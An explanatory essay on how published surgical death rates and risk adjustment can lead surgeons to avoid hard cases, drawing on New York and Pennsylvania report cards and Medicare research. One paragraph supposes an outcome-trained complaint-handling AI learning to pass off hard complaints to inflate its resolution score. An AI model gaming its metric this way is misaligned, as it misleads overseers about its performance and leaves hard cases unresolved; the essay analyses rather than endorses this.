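# Risk selection and cream-skimming when providers, and AI systems, are judged by outcomes

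## Outcome scores, risk adjustment and the choice of cases

Governments, insurers and the public judge many people and organisations by their results: hospitals by how many patients die, job-training agencies by how many trainees find work, and schools by how their pupils do in tests. A provider judged this way can raise its score by doing better work or by taking easier cases. Risk selection means accepting or refusing cases according to how their likely outcomes would affect the provider's score or pay. Cream-skimming is risk selection in which a provider takes the easy cases and leaves the hard ones to other providers or to no one.

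Heart surgery is the best-studied example. Suppose a surgeon works in a state that publishes each surgeon's death rate for coronary artery bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. A cardiologist asks her to operate on an 80-year-old man who is on dialysis and has a weakly pumping heart and diseased leg arteries. The operation may be his best option, but he has roughly a one-in-eight chance of dying within a month of it. His death would count in her published figures if he died after surgery, but not if she had declined to operate.

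Surgeons saw this difficulty long before anyone published such figures. Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon who campaigned for hospitals to disclose their results, asked in 1913 whether colleagues who thought too much about mortality would "fail to do desperate operations which we should do" (reprinted in Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017, *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*). His example was removing the stomach for cancer. He thought even a 50% death rate was justifiable, because without surgery the patients would almost certainly die. He wanted such operations to go to highly skilled surgeons whose reputations were secure enough to survive the deaths. The movement of hard cases to the providers best able to handle them is called matching. It complicates the subject because a surgeon who declines a patient may be abandoning him or sending him to someone better.

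### How New York came to score its surgeons

In the late 1980s New York's health commissioner, David Axelrod, was concerned about high death rates after bypass surgery at some of the state's hospitals. He had only raw rates, which reflect both the quality of the surgery and how ill the patients were. Shahian and colleagues report that a group including the health-services researcher Edward Hannan and the physician Mark Chassin therefore built a clinical registry, the Cardiac Surgery Reporting System, and statistical models to adjust for how ill each hospital's patients were. The University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative* dates the system to 1989.

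In 1990, the health department published each hospital's results for 1989. According to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, the department first gave the *New York Times* the figures with hospitals identified only by number, then released their names the next day. Newspapers printed rankings. In *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*, Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996), who were part of the programme, complained that early stories emphasised differences of a few tenths of a percentage point, which had no statistical or clinical significance.

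The department also had figures for individual surgeons but planned to keep their names secret. *Are Patients Entitled to Know Doctor's Record of Competence?*, a Los Angeles Times article from May 1991, described a "Dr. X" who had lost 17 of every 100 bypass patients the year before, while some of his colleagues lost fewer than 5. New York would not identify him. The department said it withheld names because one surgeon does too few operations in a year to give a stable death rate.

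Some sources date the publication of the surgeons' results to 1991, when a newspaper disclosed them, and others to 1992, when the state first released them officially. According to Chassin and colleagues, *Newsday* sued under the state's freedom of information law, won, and published the surgeons' figures in December 1991. Physicians were angry enough that the state's Cardiac Advisory Committee, a panel of heart specialists, voted overwhelmingly to advise hospitals to submit their data in a form that hid each surgeon's identity. The two sides settled in 1992. From then on the department itself released surgeons' death rates, pooled over three years, and named only surgeons who had done at least 200 operations at a single hospital in that time.

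Pennsylvania followed soon after, when its Health Care Cost Containment Council published results for hospitals and surgeons together in November 1992 (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, *Is More Information Better?*, 2003). Before 1994, these two states were the only ones with compulsory public report cards that used clinical detail beyond the ordinary hospital discharge record, so much of the later research compares them with the rest of the country.

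Patients did not desert the New York hospitals with poor scores. Chassin and colleagues report that hospitals with death rates significantly above the state average treated 8.7% of bypass patients in 1989 and 9.5% in 1993. According to MDedge, a medical news service, a 2006 analysis of New York data for 1989 to 2002 by Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein of Harvard also found no effect on hospitals' market share, but it found that surgeons with poor grades were more likely to retire or stop practising. A surgeon deciding whether to take a dangerous case therefore had reason to care about her own score, even if patients rarely looked at it.

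Public reporting of surgical results has lasted, but it has not spread everywhere. According to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), the United Kingdom is one of the few countries that publish death rates for named surgeons. New York's results come out almost three years after the operations, according to Mount Sinai.

### How a risk-adjusted score is made

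Risk adjustment corrects an outcome score for the recorded difficulty of the cases behind it. In *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018), the New York State Department of Health describes its method as follows:

1. Hospitals record about 40 risk factors for every patient, such as age, kidney function and how well the heart pumps. The department cross-checks these against its other databases and reviews a sample of medical records.
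2. Analysts fit a model to all the state's patients. It is a logistic regression, which gives each risk factor a weight according to how strongly that factor went with death, other factors being equal. From the weights they calculate each patient's predicted risk, the chance of death that the model assigns to the case from its recorded features.
3. They add up the predicted risks of all the patients a surgeon or hospital treated. The sum is the number of expected deaths.
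4. They divide the deaths that occurred by the deaths expected. This is the observed-to-expected ratio, or O/E. Below 1 is better than predicted.
5. They multiply the ratio by the statewide death rate, which turns it back into a percentage. The result is the risk-adjusted mortality rate.

In symbols, with *pᵢ* for the predicted risk of patient *i* and *O* for the number of deaths observed:

E = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

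Risk-adjusted rate = (O ÷ E) × statewide rate

The 2015 model, based on 8,356 bypass operations and 130 deaths, multiplied the odds of death by about 3.1 for dialysis, 2.7 for diseased arteries outside the heart, 2.5 for a very weakly pumping heart, and 1.07 for each year of age past 60. With these published weights, the predicted risk is about 0.2% for a 60-year-old of ordinary build with none of the listed conditions, and about 12.7% for the 80-year-old man with dialysis, bad leg arteries and a weak heart. Operating on him therefore adds 0.127 to the surgeon's expected deaths, which is her allowance for taking his case.

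In an invented example of how risk adjustment affects a ranking, the statewide death rate is 3% and two surgeons have each operated on 100 patients.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 2 | 6 |
| Observed deaths | 3 | 6 |
| Raw death rate | 3% | 6% |
| O/E | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Risk-adjusted rate | 4.5% | 3% |

Surgeon B performs better than Surgeon A after risk adjustment, even though A's raw death rate is half of B's. B treated much sicker patients and lost as many as the model predicted, while A treated fairly healthy patients and lost one more than predicted.

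Reversals like this occur in the real tables. In 2015 Maimonides Medical Center in Brooklyn had a raw death rate of 3.14% and Buffalo General Hospital had one of 2.11%. By the model's estimate, Maimonides had the sickest patients in the state, and after adjustment its rate was 2.14%, against Buffalo General's 2.62%. But chance could explain the difference between either adjusted rate and the statewide 1.56%. Most of the ranking in such a table is noise. Only one of the 38 hospitals that year, University Hospital in Brooklyn, where 6 of 36 patients died, differed from the statewide rate by more than chance could explain.

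How far the predicted risks can be trusted depends on the model's calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its predictions match actual frequencies, so that about 5 in 100 of the patients given a 5% risk die. It discriminates well if it gives higher risks to the patients who die than to those who survive. Statisticians usually report discrimination as a C statistic, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The 2015 bypass model scored 0.83, which is respectable but leaves room for a surgeon at the bedside to know things that the model does not include, and how much room is disputed.

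### Three ways to improve a score

Surgeon A, at 4.5%, would like a better number. The arithmetic offers three routes to one.

The state intended scores to improve through better care. If A's team prevents one of the three deaths by improving its technique or its nursing after the operation, O/E falls from 1.5 to 1.0 and the adjusted rate falls to 3%.

Another way to improve the score is to choose cases. Turning away patients who are old and ill on paper does little for A's score on average, because it lowers expected deaths as well as observed ones. A gains more by avoiding patients who are worse than they look on paper. Suppose ten of A's hundred patients were frail in a way for which the registry has no field. The model predicts a 2% risk for each of them, but A, having examined them, would put it at 10%. This gap between the risk a provider can see in a case and the risk the model predicts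 for it is called hidden risk. On average, one of those ten patients will die. Had A declined all ten, the record would show 90 patients, 1.8 expected deaths and 2 observed, for an O/E of 1.11 and an adjusted rate of 3.3%, although A would be operating no better than before. The ten patients would have gone to another surgeon, been given medication instead or gone untreated, and the table would not show what happened to them.

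The third way is upcoding, which means recording cases as more severe than they are. If A's hospital ticks enough extra boxes to raise the expected deaths from 2 to 3, the adjusted rate drops to 3%, the same gain as from saving a life, though no patient's outcome has changed. Chassin and colleagues report that New York checked for this in 1989 and every year from 1992, when the department compared registry entries with medical records in a sample of hospitals. Expected death rates calculated from the audited data did not differ significantly from those based on the hospitals' submissions. This is decent evidence against large-scale upcoding but weaker evidence about any single hospital, and an audit against the medical record cannot catch a doctor who exaggerates in the record itself.

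Choosing cases is harder to audit, since a refusal leaves no entry in a registry of operations. Surgeons also have reasons besides hidden risk to turn patients away. Dranove and colleagues argue that weak surgeons probably fall furthest behind good ones on the sickest patients, so a weak surgeon who operates mainly on healthy people is hard to tell from a good one. They add that even a model that is right on average may not protect a surgeon who fears a bad run. Suppose the surgeon considering the 80-year-old has had 3 deaths against 3 expected, in a state where the average death rate is 3%. If she operates and he survives, her adjusted rate improves from 3% to about 2.9%. If he dies, it rises to about 3.8%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out, but a surgeon who thinks one bad year could end her career may still refuse to operate.

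In 2006, New York's health department began excluding patients in cardiogenic shock, whose blood pressure has collapsed because the heart is failing, from the published results. It acknowledged that registry data do not always capture how much danger these patients are in, and said it wanted surgeons to be able to accept them without worrying about their scores. It is still disputed whether surgeons had been turning away high-risk patients in significant numbers.

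Dranove and colleagues point out that deaths per operation fall if surgeons operate on fewer of the sickest patients. Deaths among everyone with the disease may rise at the same time, if the sickest had the most to gain from surgery. To distinguish better care from more selective surgeons, a researcher has to follow the population at risk, meaning everyone with the condition or need, including people not accepted for the scored service. Data on operations alone are not enough because they leave those people out.

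An outcome-trained AI, a system whose developers adjust its behaviour by rewarding the results of its actions, might also learn to choose its cases. Imagine one that handles customers' complaints, is rewarded for the share it resolves, and can pass any complaint to a member of staff. If the share counts only the complaints it attempted, passing on the ones likely to go badly will raise the reward even if the system handles the rest no better. This could happen without anyone intending it, and without the system having anything like a surgeon's fear for her reputation, because training reinforces whatever behaviour came before a high reward. The system would need to be able to tell hard cases from easy ones and avoid the hard ones, and the scoring rule would have to penalise avoidance less than failure. How much harm followed would depend on who or what dealt with the cases the system declined.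 An experienced colleague with time to spare might handle the hard complaints better than the system would have, but complaints sent to an inbox that nobody reads would go unresolved.

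## Three views of what outcome scores do to hard cases

Researchers and surgeons disagree about how publishing outcome scores affects hard cases. Some argue that scores drive providers away from high-risk patients even after risk adjustment. Others answer that a good clinical model protects surgeons who accept such patients, so the fear is mostly mistaken. A third view is that some refusals benefit patients, either because a better surgeon takes the case or because the operation would have been futile. People can hold more than one of these views. Dranove and colleagues, for example, make the fullest case that scores encourage providers to choose their patients, but they also think scores can help sick patients find better hospitals.

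### Why risk adjustment may not stop selection

The first reason Dranove and colleagues expect selection is that they think doctors usually know more about a patient than even the most detailed clinical database contains. A registry may correctly record that a patient has diabetes or heart failure but not how severe or complicated the case is, so a doctor who treats the worst cases of diabetes will tend to score badly.

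Surgeons use knowledge of this kind. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*, a study of a single heart unit, found that 12.8% of referred patients did not have an operation. The surgeons thought two thirds of those patients were too high-risk. But they also turned down a good number who had low scores on EuroSCORE, a European scale of the risk of heart surgery, so they were evidently relying on their own assessments as well. The study doesn't establish that those assessments were right, or that the surgeons refused anyone to protect their results.

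A little algebra shows which patients a surgeon would refuse if she cared only about her score. Suppose her record shows *O* observed deaths and *E* expected deaths. She is considering a patient whose true risk of dying in her hands is *p*, while the model's predicted risk for him is *q*. If she operates, her observed deaths rise by *p* on average and her expected deaths rise by *q*, so the O/E she can expect is:

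(O + p) ÷ (E + q)

This is lower than her present ratio only if (O + p) × E is less than O × (E + q). Cancelling the term that appears on both sides leaves p × E < O × q, or:

p ÷ q < O ÷ E

So a patient improves a surgeon's expected score only if the ratio of the patient's true risk to predicted risk is below the surgeon's current ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E). The table shows how different patients affect the score of a surgeon who starts with 2 observed and 2 expected deaths, an O/E of 1.

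| Patients she adds | Predicted risk (q) | True risk (p) | Expected O/E afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One who is as ill as he looks on paper | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.1 ÷ 2.1 = 1.00 |
| One who is worse than he looks | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.2 ÷ 2.1 = 1.05 |
| Ten who are worse than they look | 0.10 each | 0.20 each | 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 |
| One who is better than he looks | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.05 ÷ 2.1 = 0.98 |

If the state published raw death rates, the surgeon would gain by refusing anyone whose risk was above her current death rate, including almost everyone who was visibly very ill. Risk adjustment removes that gain, but it shifts selection from visible severity to hidden risk. She still has a reason to refuse patients whose risk is higher than their records suggest, and to seek out those whose risk is lower.

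Visible severity still affects how much a mistake in the model changes a surgeon's ratio of actual to predicted deaths. A patient with a predicted risk of 1% and a true risk of 2% is also twice as likely to die as the model predicts, but he raises her ratio only from 1 to about 1.005. A surgeon who suspects that the model misses something, but can't tell in which patients, has most to fear from those with high predicted risks.

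The true risk *p* also depends on who operates and how. The United Kingdom has published the results of named heart surgeons since 2004. If a trainee operates and the patient dies, the death counts against the senior surgeon in charge. Letting the trainee operate may raise *p*, but *q* stays the same because the model does not include who operated. Ganeshan and Baburi (2021), in *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons’ Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery*, found that 77% of the trainees who answered their survey thought publication had made their training worse. Shahian and colleagues point out that a promising new treatment may also carry extra risk at first, and that surgeons whose results are public may avoid it even when fully informed patients would accept the risk.

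Cardiologists face the same problem when they perform angioplasty, which opens a blocked heart artery with a balloon passed through a blood vessel. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* warns that if a model predicts too little risk for the hardest cases, the cardiologists who take them may wrongly appear to underperform. Those who realise this will want to avoid such patients.

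### Weak surgeons and bad luck

Dranove and colleagues give two further reasons for selection, neither of which requires doctors to know anything about a patient that the model leaves out. One is that weak surgeons may avoid the sickest patients to make themselves harder to tell apart from good surgeons. This assumes that the gap between weak and good surgeons is widest for the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues have circumstantial evidence for that assumption, including earlier research in which sick patients were more willing to pay and travel for high-quality care.

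Suppose a model predicts a 1% risk of death for healthy patients and 10% for sick ones, and a good surgeon's patients die at exactly those rates. A weak surgeon loses 1.1% of her healthy patients and 18% of her sick ones. If each treats 90 healthy patients and 10 sick ones, the good surgeon's expected ratio of observed to predicted deaths (O/E) is 1.0 and the weak surgeon's is about 1.47. If the weak surgeon turns away the sick patients and treats 100 healthy ones instead, her expected ratio falls to 1.1, which can't be reliably distinguished from 1.0 on a hundred operations. So although risk adjustment removes the general incentive to avoid visibly ill patients, it may leave that incentive in place for the surgeons who are worst at treating them.

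The other reason is fear of a bad year, which can make a surgeon refuse a patient even when the adjustment is fair on average. For example, the earlier surgeon with 2 observed and 2 expected deaths might be considering a patient whose predicted risk of 10% is exactly right. If she accepts him, her ratio rises to 3 ÷ 2.1, or 1.43, if he dies and falls to 2 ÷ 2.1, or 0.95, if he survives.

The death of a healthy patient with a predicted risk of 1% would hurt her slightly more, raising the ratio to 1.49, but it is a tenth as likely. The problem is worse when the numbers are small. For a surgeon with 20 observed and 20 expected deaths, one more death in a patient with a 10% predicted risk would raise the ratio only to about 1.04.

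Many surgeons believe that their colleagues avoid such patients. All ten of the trainees whom Ganeshan and Baburi interviewed said that risk aversion was widespread, and one said that surgeons turned down cases they would once have accepted, as a way of "protecting one's numbers and reputation". Another said that no surgeon wants to be the only one in a unit accepting high-risk patients, because colleagues may take it as a sign of overconfidence. If that is right, a few cautious surgeons could make a whole department cautious. But only 44 of the 257 trainees who received the survey answered it, and they were mostly describing other people's motives.

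A doctor writing on The Health Care Blog gives an example of the kind of refusal that worries critics. Surgeons at a hospital were reluctant to operate on a patient named Joe because of his high risk score. The doctor thought the score was an overestimate and that Joe would certainly be dead within two weeks in his current condition, so refusing surgery seemed more dangerous than operating. After some argument, according to the doctor, it emerged that their real reason was that Joe's case was too likely to make the hospital look bad. This is the doctor's account, and the surgeons might have described the disagreement differently.

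### The case that good risk models protect surgeons

Edward Hannan and Mark Chassin, who helped build New York's scoring system, have long argued that surgeons have less to fear from hard cases than they think. Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017) develop this argument in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2*. They think the root cause of risk aversion is doctors' belief that the scoring models don't allow enough for the sickest patients. They find the evidence for modern clinical models reassuring and consider that belief mostly wrong.

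The p/q rule helps show why they might be right. Among the patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 10% risk, some have a higher risk and others a lower one, but *p* ÷ *q* averages about 1 across the group. A surgeon of average skill therefore gains nothing on average by refusing them all. To gain, she has to pick out the patients whose risk is higher than the model predicts, and be right often enough to matter.

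A model's errors can even favour the surgeons who take the hardest cases. If it predicts slightly too many deaths among the sickest patients, *p* ÷ *q* is below 1 for them, and accepting them will usually improve an average surgeon's score. Shahian and colleagues report that both the early New York models and a later national one overpredicted in this way.

Some of the trainees' comments fit this account. They told Ganeshan and Baburi that the British models overpredicted deaths among the highest-risk patients. If so, operating on these patients would tend to make a surgeon's results look better, yet the trainees also described surgeons avoiding them to protect those results. Someone who thinks the fear is a misperception could reasonably cite this. But several trainees also complained that the models left out crucial information, such as some measures of lung function. A model can overestimate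 the risk of death for the sickest patients as a group and still underestimate it for a patient whose lungs are worse than his record suggests.

The defenders reply that if doctors can say what makes a patient unusually dangerous to treat, a registry can often record it and the model can include it, so hidden risk should shrink as the data improve. But Shahian and colleagues concede that this has limits. Some risk factors are so rare that analysts can't estimate their effects, and simpler models leave out uncommon conditions to save doctors time. A simpler model may work almost as well as a fuller one for patients in general but still underestimate the danger to the few who have those conditions. Two or three such patients in a short period could noticeably change one surgeon's score.

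The fear of bad luck is harder to dismiss as a misperception. The surgeon whose ratio rises to 1.43 after one death has not had an unusual year, because a surgeon of average skill with 2.1 expected deaths would have three or more about a third of the time. A sound statistical test would not identify her as an outlier, and a reader who understood the figures would not think worse of her. But Shahian and colleagues acknowledge that surgeons fear the effect of one or two extra deaths on a small number of operations, and that many readers don't know how to interpret report cards. Whether her fear is mistaken depends partly on what her hospital, referring cardiologists and the local newspaper do with the number.

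The defenders' argument is therefore strongest against the belief that high-risk patients lower a surgeon's score on average. It is less persuasive to a surgeon who accepts that the model is fair but worries about how one death this year would affect her.

### The case that some refusals help patients

Ernest Codman saw both the harm and the possible good in refusing hard cases. He was an unlikely critic of publishing results. He helped found the American College of Surgeons and its committee on hospital standards, a forerunner of the body that now accredits American hospitals. In *A Study in Hospital Efficiency*, Codman (1918) complained that the trustees of charitable hospitals had their finances audited but did not record what the money produced, because they did not think it was their duty to make sure patients got good results.

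In 1913, Codman asked whether the most dangerous operations should go to a surgeon still "anxious to make a reputation" or to one who was already established. He wanted the surgeon to have skill, a secure reputation, special training on animals, and plenty of opportunities to do the operation. He doubted that the reputation of any surgeon in private practice could survive the patients' deaths.

Codman's remarks support two of the modern views. Like Dranove and colleagues, he expected concern about mortality to deter surgeons from worthwhile operations. But if that concern deterred only the less able surgeons, and their patients went to better ones, it would do some good. His solution depends on a few surgeons being safe from the consequences of their results. That safety is harder to arrange when a state publishes new figures annually, because even an eminent surgeon can have a bad year.

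Dranove and colleagues explain how scores could produce this kind of matching. The sickest patients may gain most from a good surgeon. If so, they have the strongest reason to look for one, and published results may help them find one. The best surgeons also have less reason to avoid these patients. Refusals can lead to the same matching even if patients never read the scores. Shahian and colleagues describe surgeons who recognise their limitations and decline a very high-risk patient, whose doctor then refers him to someone better qualified. Over time, doctors may learn to send such patients to the better surgeon first. Two of the trainees in the British study similarly said that fear of the consequences had kept some less experienced surgeons from making reckless decisions.

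This argument and the argument that weak surgeons hide among good ones both assume that skill matters most for the sickest patients. If so, moving those patients to better surgeons saves lives, but a weak surgeon also gains most by avoiding them. These effects can work against each other, because a weak surgeon who treats only healthy patients may have a good published score, and a sick patient looking for the best surgeon could then choose her by mistake.

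Hospitals can also match patients and surgeons internally. *Learning by Doing and Endogenous Patient-Physician Matching*, a study of New York heart surgeons, models hospitals that want to give junior surgeons practice while making use of experienced surgeons' better results. In the model, hospitals give junior surgeons patients who are less likely to die for reasons that the data don't record. This is sensible for the patients, but it could distort the scores, because senior surgeons would receive patients at higher risk than their records showed, and the adjustment would miss the difference. A state that compared surgeons by O/E could then penalise the surgeons Codman wanted to do the difficult operations.

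The benefit of matching also depends on how many refused patients reach the better surgeon. Suppose ten sick patients each have an 18% risk of dying with a weak surgeon, 8% with a strong one and 40% without surgery. If the weak surgeon operates on all of them, 1.8 will die on average. If she refuses and all ten reach the strong surgeon, 0.8 will die. If only six reach the strong surgeon and the rest go without surgery, about 2.1 will die, more than if the weak surgeon had operated. With these invented figures, at least seven of the ten must reach the strong surgeon for the refusals to save lives.

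The other possible benefit is that some patients would be better off without an operation. Shahian and colleagues suggest that when the risk is insurmountable, discussing it realistically may spare a patient and his family a hopeless procedure. They add that estimating the risk accurately and taking proper account of what the patient wants can be difficult even for very high-risk patients. Dranove and colleagues allow that moving surgery away from the sickest patients could be beneficial if surgeons had been operating on too many of them before the scores began.

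But an outcome score is a poor guide to futility. A patient deciding about surgery needs to compare his risk with the operation to his prospects without it. O/E compares his risk with the operation to the model's prediction and leaves out his prospects without it. If a hopeless operation carries a 60% risk of death and the model predicts 60%, performing it doesn't change an average surgeon's expected ratio. A patient with a true risk of 20%, a predicted risk of 10% and a 50% chance of dying without surgery would benefit greatly from an operation, but performing it would, on average, worsen the surgeon's score. Codman's stomach-cancer patients were in a similar position.

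Scores could still reduce futile surgery by making surgeons generally more cautious. The same caution might lead them to refuse patients who would have benefited, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether a refused patient was one of them. In the heart unit described in *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*, patients who did not have surgery had lower survival than those who did at every point measured over the next two years. They were also sicker to begin with, and nobody knows how they would have fared with an operation.

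### What would settle the disagreement

Few people deny that selection happens. Shahian and colleagues say that risk aversion undoubtedly exists, although its extent is uncertain. People disagree about whether surgeons refuse enough patients to matter, and whether they do so because of the scores. Surgeons' accounts can show that they feel pressure to refuse patients, but finding out how many patients go without an operation as a result requires data on the whole population at risk.

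If selection does occur, it matters whether risk adjustment removes the gain from it. Better risk-adjustment models would help with hidden risk but would do much less to reduce the fear of a bad year.

The effect on patients then depends on who, if anyone, treats those whom surgeons refuse. A study that counts refusals without following the patients can't show whether they were matched with more suitable surgeons or left without treatment.

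It is less clear how much of this applies to AI. The p/q rule would apply to any system that can choose its cases and has an incentive to improve the same kind of ratio, but fear of disgrace and pressure from colleagues are explanations of human behaviour and may not apply to AI.

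## Whether bypass surgeons turned high-risk patients away

Dranove and colleagues studied heart-attack patients to find out whether published scores had kept some people from getting bypass surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, and patients who survive the first hours nearly always end up in the hospital they first reach. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so a surgeon has time to decline. About 16% of elderly heart-attack patients in 1994 had a bypass within a year. If surgeons were avoiding very ill people, the surgery rate should have fallen among the sicker heart-attack patients, even though the same kinds of people were still having heart attacks.

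### Following everyone who had a heart attack

Dranove and colleagues used data from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. They followed two groups of elderly patients: about 1.77 million who had heart attacks, and about 968,000 who had bypass surgery, with or without a heart attack. They compared the change over time in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in all other states. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected the whole country. It assumes that nothing else happened in those two states at the same time to make their heart patients fare differently.

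They ran the analysis twice because it was unclear when surgeons would have started to react. One version dated the effect from 1991 in New York and 1993 in Pennsylvania. The other used 1993 for both, because New York published hospitals' results before surgeons'. They therefore report two numbers for most findings.

They measured how ill patients were by how much hospitals had spent on them, and how many days they had been in hospital, in the year before they entered the study. For some comparisons they split the heart-attack patients into two groups, counting the roughly 29% who had been in hospital during the previous year as sicker and the other 71% as healthier.

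In the raw figures, previous-year spending on bypass patients fell by 7% in New York and Pennsylvania between 1990 and 1994 and barely changed in the other states. Among heart-attack patients, it rose by about 8.5% in the two reporting states and 9.4% elsewhere. So bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were getting healthier even though heart-attack patients there were not. In the full analysis, the severity of bypass patients' illness fell by 3.7% to 5.3% relative to other states, depending on the measure and the starting date.

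### More operations, but only for healthier patients

Dranove and colleagues estimate that report cards raised a heart-attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year by 0.60 or 0.91 percentage points, from an average of 13.1%. The whole increase was among healthier patients, while the rate among sicker patients hardly changed.

The main estimates therefore show the additional operations going to healthier patients, but do not show surgeons operating on fewer of the sicker ones. This pattern would lower the average severity of bypass patients even if surgeons refused nobody. Two other results are closer to evidence of refusal. When the researchers compared New York and Pennsylvania only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, the bypass rate among sicker patients fell by 0.96 points, roughly a tenth of its usual level. Among sicker patients who had a bypass, previous-year spending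 rose by 5.8% in the reporting states and 13.9% elsewhere, which suggests that surgeons in the reporting states were choosing the less ill of the sicker patients.

The sicker patients also did worse afterwards. Report cards raised their rate of readmission with heart failure by about 2.3 percentage points relative to healthier patients, whose rate fell slightly. The average across all heart-attack patients was 9.4%. Report cards also raised sicker patients' rate of repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points, compared with an average rate of 5.5%. Hospital spending on heart-attack patients rose by about 4%.

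The evidence on deaths is weak. Mortality within a year rose by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, from a base of 33%, but chance could plausibly explain a change of that size. Among sicker patients, the estimate was a statistically significant 0.82 points with the later starting date for New York, but it fell to about 0.35 points and was no longer significant with the earlier date.

If sicker patients were having about as many bypasses as before, it is not obvious why their health got worse. Dranove and colleagues found that these patients had fewer angioplasties and were treated later. They suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive procedures for very ill people. That is plausible, but they did not observe hospitals making such decisions. If their explanation is right, bypass surgeons' refusals can account for only part of the harm.

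### The same records, limited to bypass patients

Most earlier research on New York had looked only at patients who had surgery, and its results were encouraging. One of the best-known studies, by Edward Hannan and colleagues, found that risk-adjusted mortality after bypass surgery fell 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, according to Leivaditis and colleagues. Dranove and colleagues showed that their Medicare records would have supported a similar conclusion if they had looked only at bypass patients.

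| Estimated effect of report cards, in percentage points | All elderly heart-attack patients | Elderly bypass patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | +0.45 | −1.02 to −1.17 |
| Readmission with heart failure | +0.50 to +0.54 | +0.14 to +0.31 |
| Readmission with another heart attack | +0.02 to +0.06 | −0.10 to −0.17 |

The left-hand column shows no sign that report cards saved lives, though a researcher with only the right-hand column would probably conclude that they did. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths after surgery to surgeons operating on healthier people, not to better care for patients with heart disease.

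Their figures do not fully establish this. Only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients had had a heart attack, so the two columns mostly describe different people. Deaths after bypass fell by about one point among patients who had been in hospital the year before, and by about as much among those who had not. A shift from the first group to the second can't explain a fall within both groups. Either surgeons were also choosing healthier patients within each group, using information that the Medicare records lack, or surgery became safer, or both. The comparison is a good reason not to judge report cards by the death rate of bypass patients, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in that rate came from better surgery.

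### How far to trust the Medicare study

The most common objection is that previous-year hospital spending is a poor measure of severity. Shahian and colleagues call it "idiosyncratic" and say that several other researchers have questioned it. About 70% of the heart-attack patients had no hospital spending in the previous year. A patient with a badly weakened heart who had stayed out of hospital would count as healthier than one who had recently had an expensive hip replacement. Spending also depends on how doctors practise. If New York's hospitals began to do more of their pre-surgery tests without admitting patients overnight, their bypass patients would look healthier even if their health had not changed.

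The measure does help predict deaths, though. Heart-attack patients who had been in hospital the year before were about 12 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those who had not. Among bypass patients the gap was less than 3 points. Previous hospital care is therefore a much poorer guide to who is likely to die after a bypass, which is what a surgeon protecting her score would care about. Because the measure is imprecise, it could just as easily hide selection as exaggerate it.

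Only two states had report cards of this kind, so anything else that changed there in the early 1990s could distort the results. Dranove and colleagues checked for this as well as they could. They still found the main shifts in surgery and heart failure when they allowed the two states to have their own long-term trend. They also found no sign that report cards had changed the number of elderly people in hospital with heart attacks.

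They warn against reading the results too negatively, because they studied at most the first four years of the programmes, when mostly the same surgeons were still at work with much the same skills. Over a longer period, some weak surgeons might give up bypass surgery and some hospitals might invest in doing it better. The later finding that New York surgeons with poor grades were more likely to stop practising is consistent with that.

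### Whether New Yorkers had to go elsewhere

Patients whom New York's surgeons refused might have looked for a surgeon in another state. According to Shahian and colleagues, a team led by Omoigui counted the New Yorkers who had bypass surgery at the Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital in Ohio. The number rose from about 61 a year in 1980–1988 to about 96 a year in 1989–1993, even though fewer patients were coming from other states. The New Yorkers were also at higher risk than the clinic's patients from anywhere else. The study became one of the most cited pieces of evidence that New York's surgeons were turning people away.

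Chassin and colleagues, who had helped run the New York programme, replied that Omoigui's team had begun its "after" period too early, in 1989. The state released its first hospital results in 1990, so refusals were unlikely to show up before 1991. They added that the predicted risk of the New Yorkers going to Cleveland changed little between 1989–1990 and 1991–1993, and that many of these patients were following long-established referral routes. The 482 New Yorkers who went to Cleveland between 1989 and 1993 made up only 0.65% of the New Yorkers who had bypasses in those years.

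Their point about scale is convincing, up to a limit. The increase was about 35 patients a year, when New Yorkers were having nearly 15,000 bypasses a year. Even if New York's surgeons had refused all 35, that would be only about 0.2% of operations. But surgeons would mostly refuse very ill patients, and New York's hospitals operated on only 804 patients with a predicted risk above 7.5% in 1990, so 35 is equal to about 4% of that number. Refused patients could also have gone to places other than Cleveland.

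Peterson and colleagues used Medicare records to find where elderly New Yorkers had bypass surgery between 1987 and 1992, counting every destination. The share who left the state fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, according to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, which also reports that elderly heart-attack patients in New York became more likely to have a bypass. Shahian and colleagues report that the patients who left were no sicker on the recorded measures than those who stayed. This is good evidence that refused patients were not leaving New York in large numbers, but it does not rule out that some stayed in the state and had no operation.

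### High-risk operations in New York, England and California

Chassin and colleagues' strongest evidence is that the number of New York bypass patients with a predicted risk above 7.5% rose 73%, from 804 in 1990 to 1,391 in 1992. Shahian and colleagues report that the number of low-risk patients rose by only 11.4%. The growth in high-risk patients would be hard to explain if New York's surgeons had been turning them away in large numbers.

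There are reasons to be cautious about this figure. Bypass surgery was spreading to older and sicker people for other reasons, and there is no comparison with other states to show how fast high-risk surgery would have grown without report cards. Hospitals may also have recorded risk factors more thoroughly once these affected their scores. *Newsday* did not publish surgeons' names until December 1991, so most of the period shows only the effect of naming hospitals, and surgeons might react much more strongly to being named themselves.

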